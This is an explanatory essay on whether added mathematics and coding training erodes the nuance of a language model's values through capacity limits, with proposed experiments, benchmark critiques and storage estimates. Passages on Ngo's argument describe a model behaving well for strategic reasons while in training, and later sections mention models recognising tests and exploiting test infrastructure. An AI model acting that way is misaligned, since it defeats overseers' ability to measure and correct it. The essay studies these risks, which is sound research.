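# Capacity competition between capabilities and values in one neural network

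## How skills and values share one network

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a text to produce the next piece of text. The parameters hold everything the model has learned, including Finnish grammar, Python, and the tendency to refuse when someone asks for help stalking a former partner. Capacity competition occurs when learning one thing makes the network worse at another because the network is too small for both. The distinguishing sign is that a larger network trained on the same data would lose less.

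Competition between capabilities and values could be hard to notice. Developers keep adding mathematics and programming to their models' training. If a network lacks the capacity for everything it is trained on, a model that once weighed many considerations might end up with a few blunt rules, and it would still pass a test that only measures whether it refuses to help build a bomb. Broader training might make nuanced values coarser, or models might grow fast enough to keep those values intact. Which of these happens might depend on the model's size.

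### How a network comes by its skills and values

Before training, the network's parameters are random. In each training step, the network produces an output, a formula scores it, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in whichever direction would have improved the score. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times, and developers divide it into stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a sequence in which each stage starts from the parameters the previous one left, so every stage revises the same set of parameters.

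Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge and varied body of text. The open model Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, according to its developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

The next stage is mid-training, which Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* as strengthening chosen capabilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while keeping general competence intact. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of its pretraining data, and then trained on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the version, to extend the length of text it can handle. The material is concentrated, though, and *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift from general web text towards code, science and reasoning while parameter updates shrink almost to zero,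 which can help consolidate what the network has just learned.

Fine-tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant. In the simplest form, the network learns to imitate sample answers. In a common variant, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Developers do much of their deliberate teaching of values during fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

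*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents such a chain for a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning started from the final mid-training checkpoint, preference training started from the fine-tuned model, and two rounds of RL followed. At each RL step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 prompts, and a checking program scored them. The objective consisted only of the checker's score and a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The second round used only mathematics problems, and training on them changed the same parameters that stored whatever the earlier stages had taught the model about conduct.

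This procedure sets aside no parameters for values. Gradient descent changes whichever parameters reduce the error on the current examples, and that error doesn't measure what else those parameters do. Values also form over the course of training, rather than at a single point after which a developer could protect them from further changes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing synthetic text into the pretraining data improves a model's alignment (roughly, its tendency to behave as its developers intend), and that this effect complements that of later training stages.

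Studies of the insides of models point to the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models tuned for harmlessness with models tuned for helpfulness and looked for the neurons (individual computing units) that mattered to each aim. The two aims shared around 15,000 neurons but needed different patterns of activity from them. The paper offers this as the reason training for safety can make a model less helpful and training for helpfulness can make it less safe. It calls this trade-off the alignment tax, a name researchers also give to losses of reasoning ability after safety training. Shared neurons don't show that a network is short of capacity, however, because two uses of one neuron can conflict even when the network has plenty of room elsewhere.

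Some refusal behaviour is local. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gathers studies that traced refusals to particular components in particular families of models. It also cautions that this does not make safety as a whole a filter at the end of the network. That seems right, because a component that triggers refusals still depends on the rest of the network to identify which requests to refuse.

### Capacity, value representation and nuance

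Capacity is how much a network of a given size can learn and keep. Researchers measure it in stored bits, or they count the features that the network can keep apart, a feature being an internal pattern that responds to some property of the text, such as its language or a threatening tone. (That count can exceed the number of dimensions in the network's internal state, because features may overlap slightly; researchers call this superposition.)

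A model's value representation consists of the internal features and dispositions by which it tells morally relevant cases apart and weighs them when it acts. This definition includes both understanding and motivation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, observes that pretraining on human writing requires a model to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, but that a system can understand such concepts without being motivated by them. He thinks this early understanding makes it more likely, though not certain, that the concepts will also shape the model's motives.

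If capacity ran short, a model's knowledge of what people find cruel or unfair would probably hold up better than the weight it gives that knowledge when it acts. A model needs the knowledge to predict human text, so training on novels and newspapers supports it whether or not anybody cares about the model's conduct. Giving it weight in decisions improves the training score only where training rewards good conduct, which a long run of mathematics problems doesn't do. A model could therefore stop treating a doctor's white lie and a salesman's fraud differently when it acts but still explain how they differ, so an ethics quiz wouldn't detect the change.

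The nuance of a value representation is the number and fineness of the distinctions it supports. One coarse rule, such as refusing harmful requests, has little nuance, but even a single value can have a lot. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes three ways of being honest. One person considers whether they can fully endorse what they are saying, another whether listeners might hear a stronger claim than intended, and a third whether rigorous methods support the statement. A model that had learned all three could tell an overstatement from an unsupported guess, while a model with only a rule against stating falsehoods might not catch either.

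Researchers have found single directions in a model's internal state that seem to track something like general goodness or badness. Such a direction is more of a pointer to what the rest of the network has learned about goodness. Similarly, a direction for "elephant" would be useless in a network that had learned nothing about elephants. Most of the space that a value takes up must lie in the connections that hold this knowledge, so finding a single direction for a value is poor evidence that the value takes up little space.

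### The argument that smarter systems simplify their goals

In 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out an argument that increasingly intelligent systems will tend towards very simple goals. Ngo's argument makes no reference to the size of the network, but it is one source of the worry about coarser values. He offered it as a reconstruction of the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI may pursue goals of no value to humans. Ngo added that he did not necessarily endorse the argument, and that Yudkowsky might not either. In a later post, *distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo notes that Yudkowsky disagrees with the emphasis on compression.

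The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. More intelligent systems find more patterns, so their representations should be more compressed. Ngo leaves open which part of training causes this compression.

A system has to represent its goals, and Ngo assumes that the pressure towards compression affects goals much as it affects beliefs. He suggests that the simplest goals are those that one can evaluate piece by piece and then add up, and that have no awkward limits on where they apply. For example, making as many of some object as possible within reach of light signals is a simpler goal than filling this room with them, because the human notion of a room has fuzzy edges. If this simplification goes far enough, the system ends up wanting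 to fill the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people, which Ngo, after Yudkowsky, calls squiggles.

Ngo argues that training may not prevent this, even though squiggle-making would earn poor scores, because a system that understands it is in training may behave well for strategic reasons. Its behaviour then depends very little on its goals, so any pressure towards simplicity can change those goals without training counteracting it.

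Ngo sees utilitarian philosophers as a human precedent. His earlier post, *Value systematization*, describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they come to regard honesty, dignity and kindness as approximations to maximising welfare. They still behave much as before in everyday situations, but may diverge sharply from other people in unfamiliar ones, because the old distinctions no longer matter to them for their own sake.

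In a follow-up post, Ngo corrected the first step. Compression makes knowledge slower to use. One could in principle deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model of particle physics, but anyone who needs a chemical fact quickly needs to have it stored. He gives the example of a park ranger who knows many facts about local animals and then learns evolutionary theory. The ranger could in principle forget the many facts that the theory explains and derive them again, but keeping them is far more useful, so the total amount stored goes up.

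Ngo therefore replaced compression with the weaker claim that intelligence puts pressure on representations to become more systematic, with details arranged under general principles from which one could rederive them. He still expected this pressure to affect goals too, partly because an agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will act incoherently. But he also took seriously the possibility that AI systems would resist changes to their own goals, even if this made them somewhat less intelligent. The revised claim gives much less reason to expect a loss of nuance than the original did, since the ranger who has learned about evolution can still tell every animal apart.

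Readers of the posts raised other objections to the original claim. One pointed out that smarter minds represent more things in total. A great mathematician may represent calculus more compactly than other people do and still know far more mathematics overall. Similarly, a dog's goals seem richer than a paramecium's, and a human's richer still. Another reader replied that simplifying a representation doesn't make a system more intelligent if it makes the representation less useful, and that very intelligent systems wouldn't need to do this because they would have enough storage for the fuller version.

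A further exchange clarifies the disagreement. A commenter described a system whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the first ten whole numbers, and which then learns the concept of an even number. It can now describe its goal more briefly without changing it. Ngo answered with a messier case, in which someone has a goal about air, which they think is a basic substance, and then learns that air is a mixture of gases in certain proportions. They can define air by its composition, which leaves endless borderline cases, or they can let the goal shift to the simpler concept of a gas, which loses part of the original goal.

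Moral concepts seem more like air than like even numbers, so Ngo's reply is somewhat persuasive. But it also assumes that the system will favor the tidy concept over the accurate one, and it is not obvious why a system with enough capacity for both would do so.

### What a shortage of space would add

The reply about storage assumes that storage is adequate. If the ranger's memory is full, the ranger cannot keep both the theory and the facts, even when keeping both would be more intelligent. Limited capacity would then be a reason to compress where intelligence alone gives none. The compression would also be lossy, which is the kind that harms nuance.

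Which distinctions would go first? Some help comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

As they remark, 90% accuracy may take far less information than 100%. The same may be true of handling dangerous requests. A rule that refuses anything mentioning explosives would deal with many of the bad cases. Exceptions for the novelist, the chemistry teacher and the worried parent each take more information and cover only a few cases. If those cases are rare in training, a network short of space loses little training score by keeping the blunt rule and dropping the exceptions. This is an extrapolation,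 since the tasks in the paper were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following.

The same work also gives a reason to worry less. When the program can use a pretrained model, it can need very little extra information, and 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. If the disposition to weigh moral cases takes as little information once the concepts are in place, a network would free almost no capacity by dropping it. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much must be added to a finished model, not whether the addition would survive further training on something else.

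Ngo's original argument also differs from the argument from shortage in what it implies about network size. If intelligence itself drives the compression, as Ngo originally argued, larger and more capable models should have simpler goals. But if the cause is a shortage of capacity, a larger network trained on the same data should keep finer distinctions, and its values should become coarser only where new skills need more capacity than the network has.

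## How to test whether new skills cost a model its values

Suppose a developer adds a lot of mathematics and coding to a model's training, and the model's score on a test of values falls from 75 to 66. Limited capacity could explain the drop, but so could several other problems, and a larger network would fix only some of them. A useful experiment changes something for which these explanations predict different results.

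### Four causes of value loss, and a loss that is only apparent

A shortage of capacity produces the competition already described, in which whatever improves the skills makes the values worse, and the reverse.

Gradient conflict occurs when two examples in the same training step, such as a coding example and an example of good conduct, would change the same parameters in opposite directions. Gradient descent then takes a compromise step that works badly for at least one of them. Researchers can measure these conflicts directly.

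Dilution reduces the share of training that teaches conduct. If 2% of the training examples teach conduct and the developer doubles the number of other examples, that share falls to about 1%. A model of any size may then get too little training in conduct.

Overwriting depends on order. A later stage, such as the mathematics-only round in OLMo 2's training, changes parameters that value training had set.

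A model's behaviour can also get worse while its value representation survives. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to 96%, even when they did this at the end of the new training. The retraining included none of the tested answers, so the model must have kept them.

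The same researchers found a similar result with refusals. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat refused every request in a standard set of harmful requests. After training on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent, it refused none. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the old values had survived, because ten examples might be enough to teach a blunt refusal rule from scratch. The biography experiment avoids that problem by testing only what the refresher left out, and a test of values should do the same.

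A hidden representation may eventually decay. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the omitted rules but could still interpret them in context. Their representations of those rules began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training, as random noise in the parameter updates accumulated. Halving the learning rate (the size of each training step) would roughly double the time before behaviour changed and quadruple the time before the representations decayed.

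The fine-tuning in that experiment introduced no new rules, so nothing new was competing for capacity. If a value representation has decayed after long skill training, the decay alone doesn't show that the skills required the capacity it used.

The timing of the test matters too. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a network on new invented biographies and tracked its recall of old ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly eroded, although those facts never reappeared in training. They argue that the new facts had a narrow range of answers, so learning them shifted the internal states for all facts in the same direction. This hid the old facts but left the differences between them mostly intact. In their account, the shift became a hindrance once the network had learned the new facts individually,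 and further training reversed it. Smaller changes to individual facts kept accumulating and caused the lasting erosion.

Whether values go through the same cycle of collapse and recovery is an open question. If they do, a single measurement could fall in either phase, so an experimenter should test the model at several points during skill training.

### What each explanation predicts

Most of the predictions below follow from the definitions. "Held constant" means that the amount of value data and its share of training both stay the same while the skills become more varied.

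| Explanation | Larger model, same data | Value data held constant | More value data | Different order of training | A little value training repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of capacity | Loss shrinks, most of all where skills are broadest | Loss remains | Values improve and skills get worse | Changes which side loses, but something still does | Values improve and skills get worse |
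| Gradient conflict | Loss may persist despite spare room | Loss remains | Compromise moves towards values | Separate stages avoid the conflict at each step but allow overwriting | Values improve; skills may slip where the two aims pull apart |
| Dilution | Similar loss at every size | Loss disappears | Values improve at little cost to skills | Little change | Modest improvement, in line with the extra practice |
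| Overwriting | Loss often shrinks, though findings differ | Loss remains if value training still comes first | Helps if mixed into the later training | Loss disappears when value training comes last | Values improve, but distinctions missing from the refresher stay lost |
| Behaviour changes, representation survives | No firm prediction | Loss may still appear | Helps if mixed into the later training | Behaviour follows whichever training came last | Rapid recovery, including distinctions missing from the refresher |

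Model size is the easiest of these to misread. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They crossed five model sizes with twelve subject areas, five amounts of new data, and five proportions of old pretraining data mixed in with the new. Smaller models forgot more, which is what a shortage of capacity predicts. But mixing in just 1% of old data prevented the forgetting, at no cost to performance on the new subject. They fitted this formula for the error on old data after fine-tuning:

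$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{((1+Bp)N)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_0$ is the error before fine-tuning, $D$ is the amount of new data, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the proportion of old data in the mix. The other letters are constants for each subject. Since $(1+Bp)$ multiplies $N$, replaying old data has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the model. For code from GitHub, where $B$ is 1,512, replaying 1% has the same effect as making the model 16 times larger.

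Bethune and colleagues suspect that small models have to divide their capacity between tasks. But if a small model can keep its old knowledge and learn the new subject equally well after a 1% change in its data, it probably had room for both. Their result looks more like overwriting than a shortage of capacity, with the overwriting doing more damage in small networks.

Studies disagree on whether larger models forget less. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting got worse as models grew from one to seven billion parameters, perhaps because the larger models performed better to begin with and had more to lose. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger models resisted forgetting better. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent dependence on size in seven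 models of up to 80 billion parameters. An experimenter should therefore compare each model with one of the same size, trained the same way but without the extra skills.

### Crossing model size with breadth of skills

The decisive experiment trains models of several sizes on several breadths of skills, with the same amount of value data in every run. The narrowest run might add only mathematics, and the broadest might add twenty different skills. If $V$ is the value score, the cost of breadth at size $N$ is

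$$\Delta(N) = V(N, \text{narrow}) - V(N, \text{broad})$$

The key result is $\Delta(\text{small}) - \Delta(\text{large})$, the statistical interaction between size and breadth. It should be clearly positive if capacity is short.

The scores below are invented. In both grids, skill and value data are mixed throughout training. The broad runs add more skill data, so the amount of value data stays the same but makes up a smaller share of the total.

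| Invented value scores | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid A:** narrow | 70 | 74 | 78 | |
| Broad | 52 | 66 | 77 | 9 |
| Broad, value share restored | 54 | 67 | 77 | 8 |
| **Grid B:** narrow | 70 | 74 | 78 | |
| Broad | 61 | 65 | 69 | 9 |
| Broad, value share restored | 70 | 74 | 78 | 0 |

Broad training lowers scores by nine points on average in both grids. In grid A, the smallest model loses 18 points and the largest loses one, so the interaction is 17 points. Restoring the value data's share barely reduces the loss, which suggests a capacity shortage. In grid B, every model loses nine points, so the interaction is zero. That is evidence against a capacity shortage, but it doesn't establish dilution, because gradient conflict could also lower every model's score by the same amount. The loss in grid B disappears when the value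 data's share is restored, which is the evidence for dilution.

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, ran a grid of experiments like this for translation. They trained models of four sizes on about 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs and varied the amount of data from other languages. When the Spanish pairs made up a fifth of the data, the other languages severely harmed Spanish translation in models with 11 and 44 million parameters, did no harm at 176 million, and clearly improved it at 705 million.

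Shaham and colleagues also split a fixed amount of other data among one, four or fourteen languages, and the number of languages made little difference. The number of skills may likewise be a poor measure of how much a network has to learn, so an experiment on values should vary the number of skills and the amount of skill data separately.

An experiment at one model size can't isolate the effect of limited capacity. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model of 1.5 million parameters to convert online slang into standard spelling in up to twelve languages. As Rahbar added languages, average performance ended about 40% below its peak, and about 52% below when the total data was capped. Rahbar concludes that the volume of data doesn't explain the decline. But the cap also left less training data for each language, which could have made the fall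 steeper. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of fewer parameters per language from the effects of less exposure to each language or interference between languages.

Even a full grid can mislead if the largest models score close to the maximum, because the test could miss distinctions they have lost. This problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores had bunched together. An interaction is also harder to estimate than an average. It combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and each score has a standard error of two points, the interaction has a standard error of four points.

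### Choosing what to measure

Refusal rates are easy to collect, but they cannot show a loss of nuance, because a model that simply refuses every question about explosives can reject the same harmful requests as a model with better judgment. Adding harmless requests that look dangerous would reveal the difference, but only in how the models decide what to refuse. Many moral choices, such as how frankly to criticise a friend's work, don't involve a request that anyone would refuse.

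Thede and colleagues use refusal as one of many measures and separate what a model can do from what it does by default. Their results show how much a narrow set of tests can miss. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following changed by less than 1%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring nuance. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with at least 20 criteria that experts in moral philosophy wrote for judging a model's reasoning. Another model decides which criteria a response meets. Some criteria cover harmful advice, and others cover how well the reasoning weighs conflicting considerations. Averaged over 14 models, the written-out reasoning met 81% of the criteria on harm and 48% of those on weighing in the paper's table (its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%). Gemini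 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B were about four points apart on harm but 38 points apart on weighing, so a test that covered only harm would have missed most of the difference between them.

Longer reasoning tends to meet more of the criteria in *MoReBench*, so if skill training makes a model write more, its score could rise without any improvement in its values. In several model families, a smaller model outscored the largest, and *MoReBench* suggests this is because small models write out steps that large ones handle implicitly. The paper also offers a version of the score divided by length, but this gives no extra credit to a model that makes twice as many good points in twice as many words.

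Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark understates models' ability because many of its criteria are too specific. When they had models rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They may be right about the models' ability, but the rewritten test seems worse for detecting lost nuance. It barely separates Gemma 3 4B, a small model that scored 89.0, from the far more capable GPT-5.4, which scored 89.9, so it probably wouldn't detect the loss of a few fine distinctions.

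Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write their own criteria for each dilemma. Four small models covered 81% to 86% of the considerations in the human lists, but their analyses of the same dilemmas scored only 54% to 58%. So a model can list a relevant consideration when asked for criteria and still omit it from its analysis. If broad skill training lowers the analysis score but not the coverage of the lists, the model has probably kept its moral knowledge but stopped applying it unprompted.

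Other tests make a model choose between values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines whether models' choices among seven moral principles form a consistent ranking. For example, a model that ranks fairness above loyalty and loyalty above authority should also rank fairness above authority. Consistency is worth checking, but a model could lose nuance and do better on this test, because a crude ranking that ignores circumstances is perfectly consistent.

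Average agreement with people has a similar weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes results from the Moral Machine, a large study of dilemmas facing self-driving cars. Larger models matched people's overall preferences, but gave almost deterministic answers where people's responses were more graded. If 70% of people would swerve and a model always swerves, it agrees with the majority but doesn't reflect the other 30%. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that agreement with people rises with model size, which is another reason to compare each model with a twin of its own size.

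Some newer benchmarks ask for more than a choice between two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores proposed compromises. GPT-5 scored 95.5 for integrating the competing values, while people scored 73.8. But proposing a good compromise depends more on moral understanding than on motivation, so a model might do well on this benchmark and still act badly.

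A more direct test of nuance would use pairs of cases that differ in one detail. In some pairs the detail would matter morally, such as whether a patient has asked to hear the truth, and in others it wouldn't, such as the patient's name. A model would earn credit for changing its judgement only when the detail matters. This would detect both models that miss relevant details because they apply blunt rules and models that react erratically to irrelevant ones. Zhu and Lazar cite evidence of the second problem from work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

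A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal states. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures the loss of a representation by how far a probe's accuracy falls after new training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that probes can read moral categories from a language model's middle layers. Probing could therefore reveal values that survive a change in behaviour.

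It is easy to read too much into a successful probe, though. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe identified one class of inputs 98% of the time in the original network and 45% of the time in a network retrained without that class. A value probe therefore needs to be compared with the same kind of probe on a model that never had the value training. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) adds that representations can seem to forget less than outputs because they had gained less in the first place. In one of its experiments, both lost nearly all of what they had gained. Even a sound probe can show only that a model understands a value, not that the value motivates what it does.

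Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions, test motivation more directly. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) is a benchmark for values in such tasks. But incompetence can look like bad values. For example, a model might fail to warn a customer about a fault because it lost track of the task. Skill training makes such lapses less likely, so it could improve a model's measured values even if its actual values had become coarser.

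Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *EvalSafetyGap* mentions a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, on models that exploited the test infrastructure or visible test cases instead of completing the task. Recognition is a particular problem for the size-by-breadth experiment. If larger models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, they will seem to have kept values that smaller models lost, which is also what a shortage of capacity predicts. Experimenters can run each task with and without cues that suggest a test. If the largest models score much worse without the cues, their apparent resistance to broad skill training may come from recognising the test.

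## How much a network can store and how training divides the space

New skills can crowd out values only if the network has little spare capacity. To measure how much a network can store, researchers train networks on data whose information content they know exactly, then calculate how much of it each network has kept.

### Counting stored bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so knowing one fact never helped a model guess another. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits to specify (the base-2 logarithm of 67,200), and the five attributes together take about 47. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the facts as English sentences, trained language models on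 nothing else, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training included each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it included each fact only 100 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost none of the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

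Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did away with the English as well. Their models trained on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per string. A model that has memorised part of a string finds it less surprising, so a compression program that uses the model's predictions can write the string in fewer bits. The saving is the amount stored. For $n$ strings of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$,

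$$\text{stored bits} = nS\log_2 V - \text{compressed length using the trained model}$$

As the researchers added strings, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of up to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

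A result from October 2026 seems at first to contradict the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest transformer (the standard design for language models) that could memorise $K$ random facts perfectly. The required width $d$, the number of dimensions in the model's internal state, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

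$$d_{\min} = 2.756\,\ln(K + 80.6) - 10.09$$

For 49,920 facts, the network needed 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a list of $d$ numbers for every token. But each person or thing in these facts had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts until it held 99% of the parameters. With the table included, the six largest datasets give 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found. The formula is also based on fewer than 50,000 facts, and nobody has checked whether it holds when the embedding table has a fixed size.

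Morris and colleagues got almost twice as much, probably in part because their strings required no knowledge of language. The models that learned biographies also had to learn how English sentences express facts, which the count of 2 bits leaves out. The result also depends on training. Basareh and colleagues showed each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings extensively. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the networks needed far more parameters for the same facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had small transformers memorise random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. No single figure holds for all networks, but 2 to 4 bits is a reasonable working range. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between facts and parameters to estimate the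 size of models whose developers keep it secret.

### A full store

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 25 billion, or roughly 3 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of similar size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. That is 56 trillion bits, or between 2,200 and 4,000 times what the 7-billion-parameter model can store. Even if each token carried only one bit of new information, the text would contain at least 600 times as much information as the model can store.

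A network's storage seems much less scarce if one counts only encyclopaedic facts. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. This rough estimate suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold most of what people would think worth looking up, but it can't also hold everything else on the web that would help it predict the next word.

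Training uses whatever capacity a network has, so a heavily trained model has no spare capacity for the next skill. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity ran out. With still more text, the models kept less about particular passages and learned more general patterns.

Even a network that is full can learn a new skill without noticeable damage. The least useful information it stores might be the exact wording of an obscure web page, which it could lose with little consequence. Whether a model loses its values when it learns a skill depends on what training removes to make room, and so on how training divides the network's capacity.

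### Who gets a dimension

Width, like parameter count, limits how much a network can store. The internal state of a network of width $d$ is a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a feature is typically a direction in that space. Only $d$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a network that holds more than $d$ features must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. An active feature then produces faint traces of the features it overlaps with, but the network can usually filter these out if features are rarely active together.

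Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in tiny networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The matrix $W$ gives each feature its direction, $b$ shifts the outputs, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which removes much of the unwanted overlap. The training loss weighted some features more heavily than others. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

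A feature could get its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or go unlearned, and the changes between these outcomes were sharp. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain who gets what. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

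$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the feature's direction, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$. A feature's capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. It is ½ for each of two equally strong features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension, and ⅖ for each corner of the pentagon. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than $d$.

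Training tries to make the error $L$ as small as possible within that limit. Suppose a little more capacity would reduce the error more if it went to feature A than to feature B. Then moving capacity from B to A improves the score, and the network can go on improving until the two benefits are equal, or until A has a whole dimension or B has nothing left. If $\lambda$ is the benefit at which the budget runs out, the best allocation satisfies

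$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\ge \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 1\\ = \lambda & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1\\ \le \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 0\end{cases}$$

One can think of $\lambda$ as the minimum benefit that each bit of added capacity must bring. A very important feature still benefits by more than $\lambda$ when it has a full dimension, while a very unimportant one benefits by less than $\lambda$ even from its first small amount of capacity. Adding a valuable new skill to training raises $\lambda$, and features that were barely above it may then get no capacity. The rule assumes that training finds the best allocation, which real training might not.

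How often a feature occurs matters as well. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of toy network on 10,000 features. When the network was too narrow, it represented some features well and others hardly at all, even if every feature was equally common and equally important. Above a critical width, it represented all of them. That width grows roughly as

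$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $\bar{E}$ is the average number active at once. When some features were more common than others, the common ones occupied more dimensions, and the rarest were the last to be represented at all.

The formula is partly reassuring because the total number of features affects the required width only through a logarithm. Adding features for debugging code therefore raises that width only slightly if they are never active alongside features for moral judgement. Moral features are still at a disadvantage if they are rare. Guo and colleagues assume that features are directions and treat the overlaps between them as random noise, and they haven't tested whether the result holds in other kinds of network.

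### Facts that never get in

The toy network results suggest that a rare item might get no space at all, rather than a small share. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found this in real language models in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They generated biographies much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with five random attributes per person, and mixed them into educational web text. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. To test whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly.

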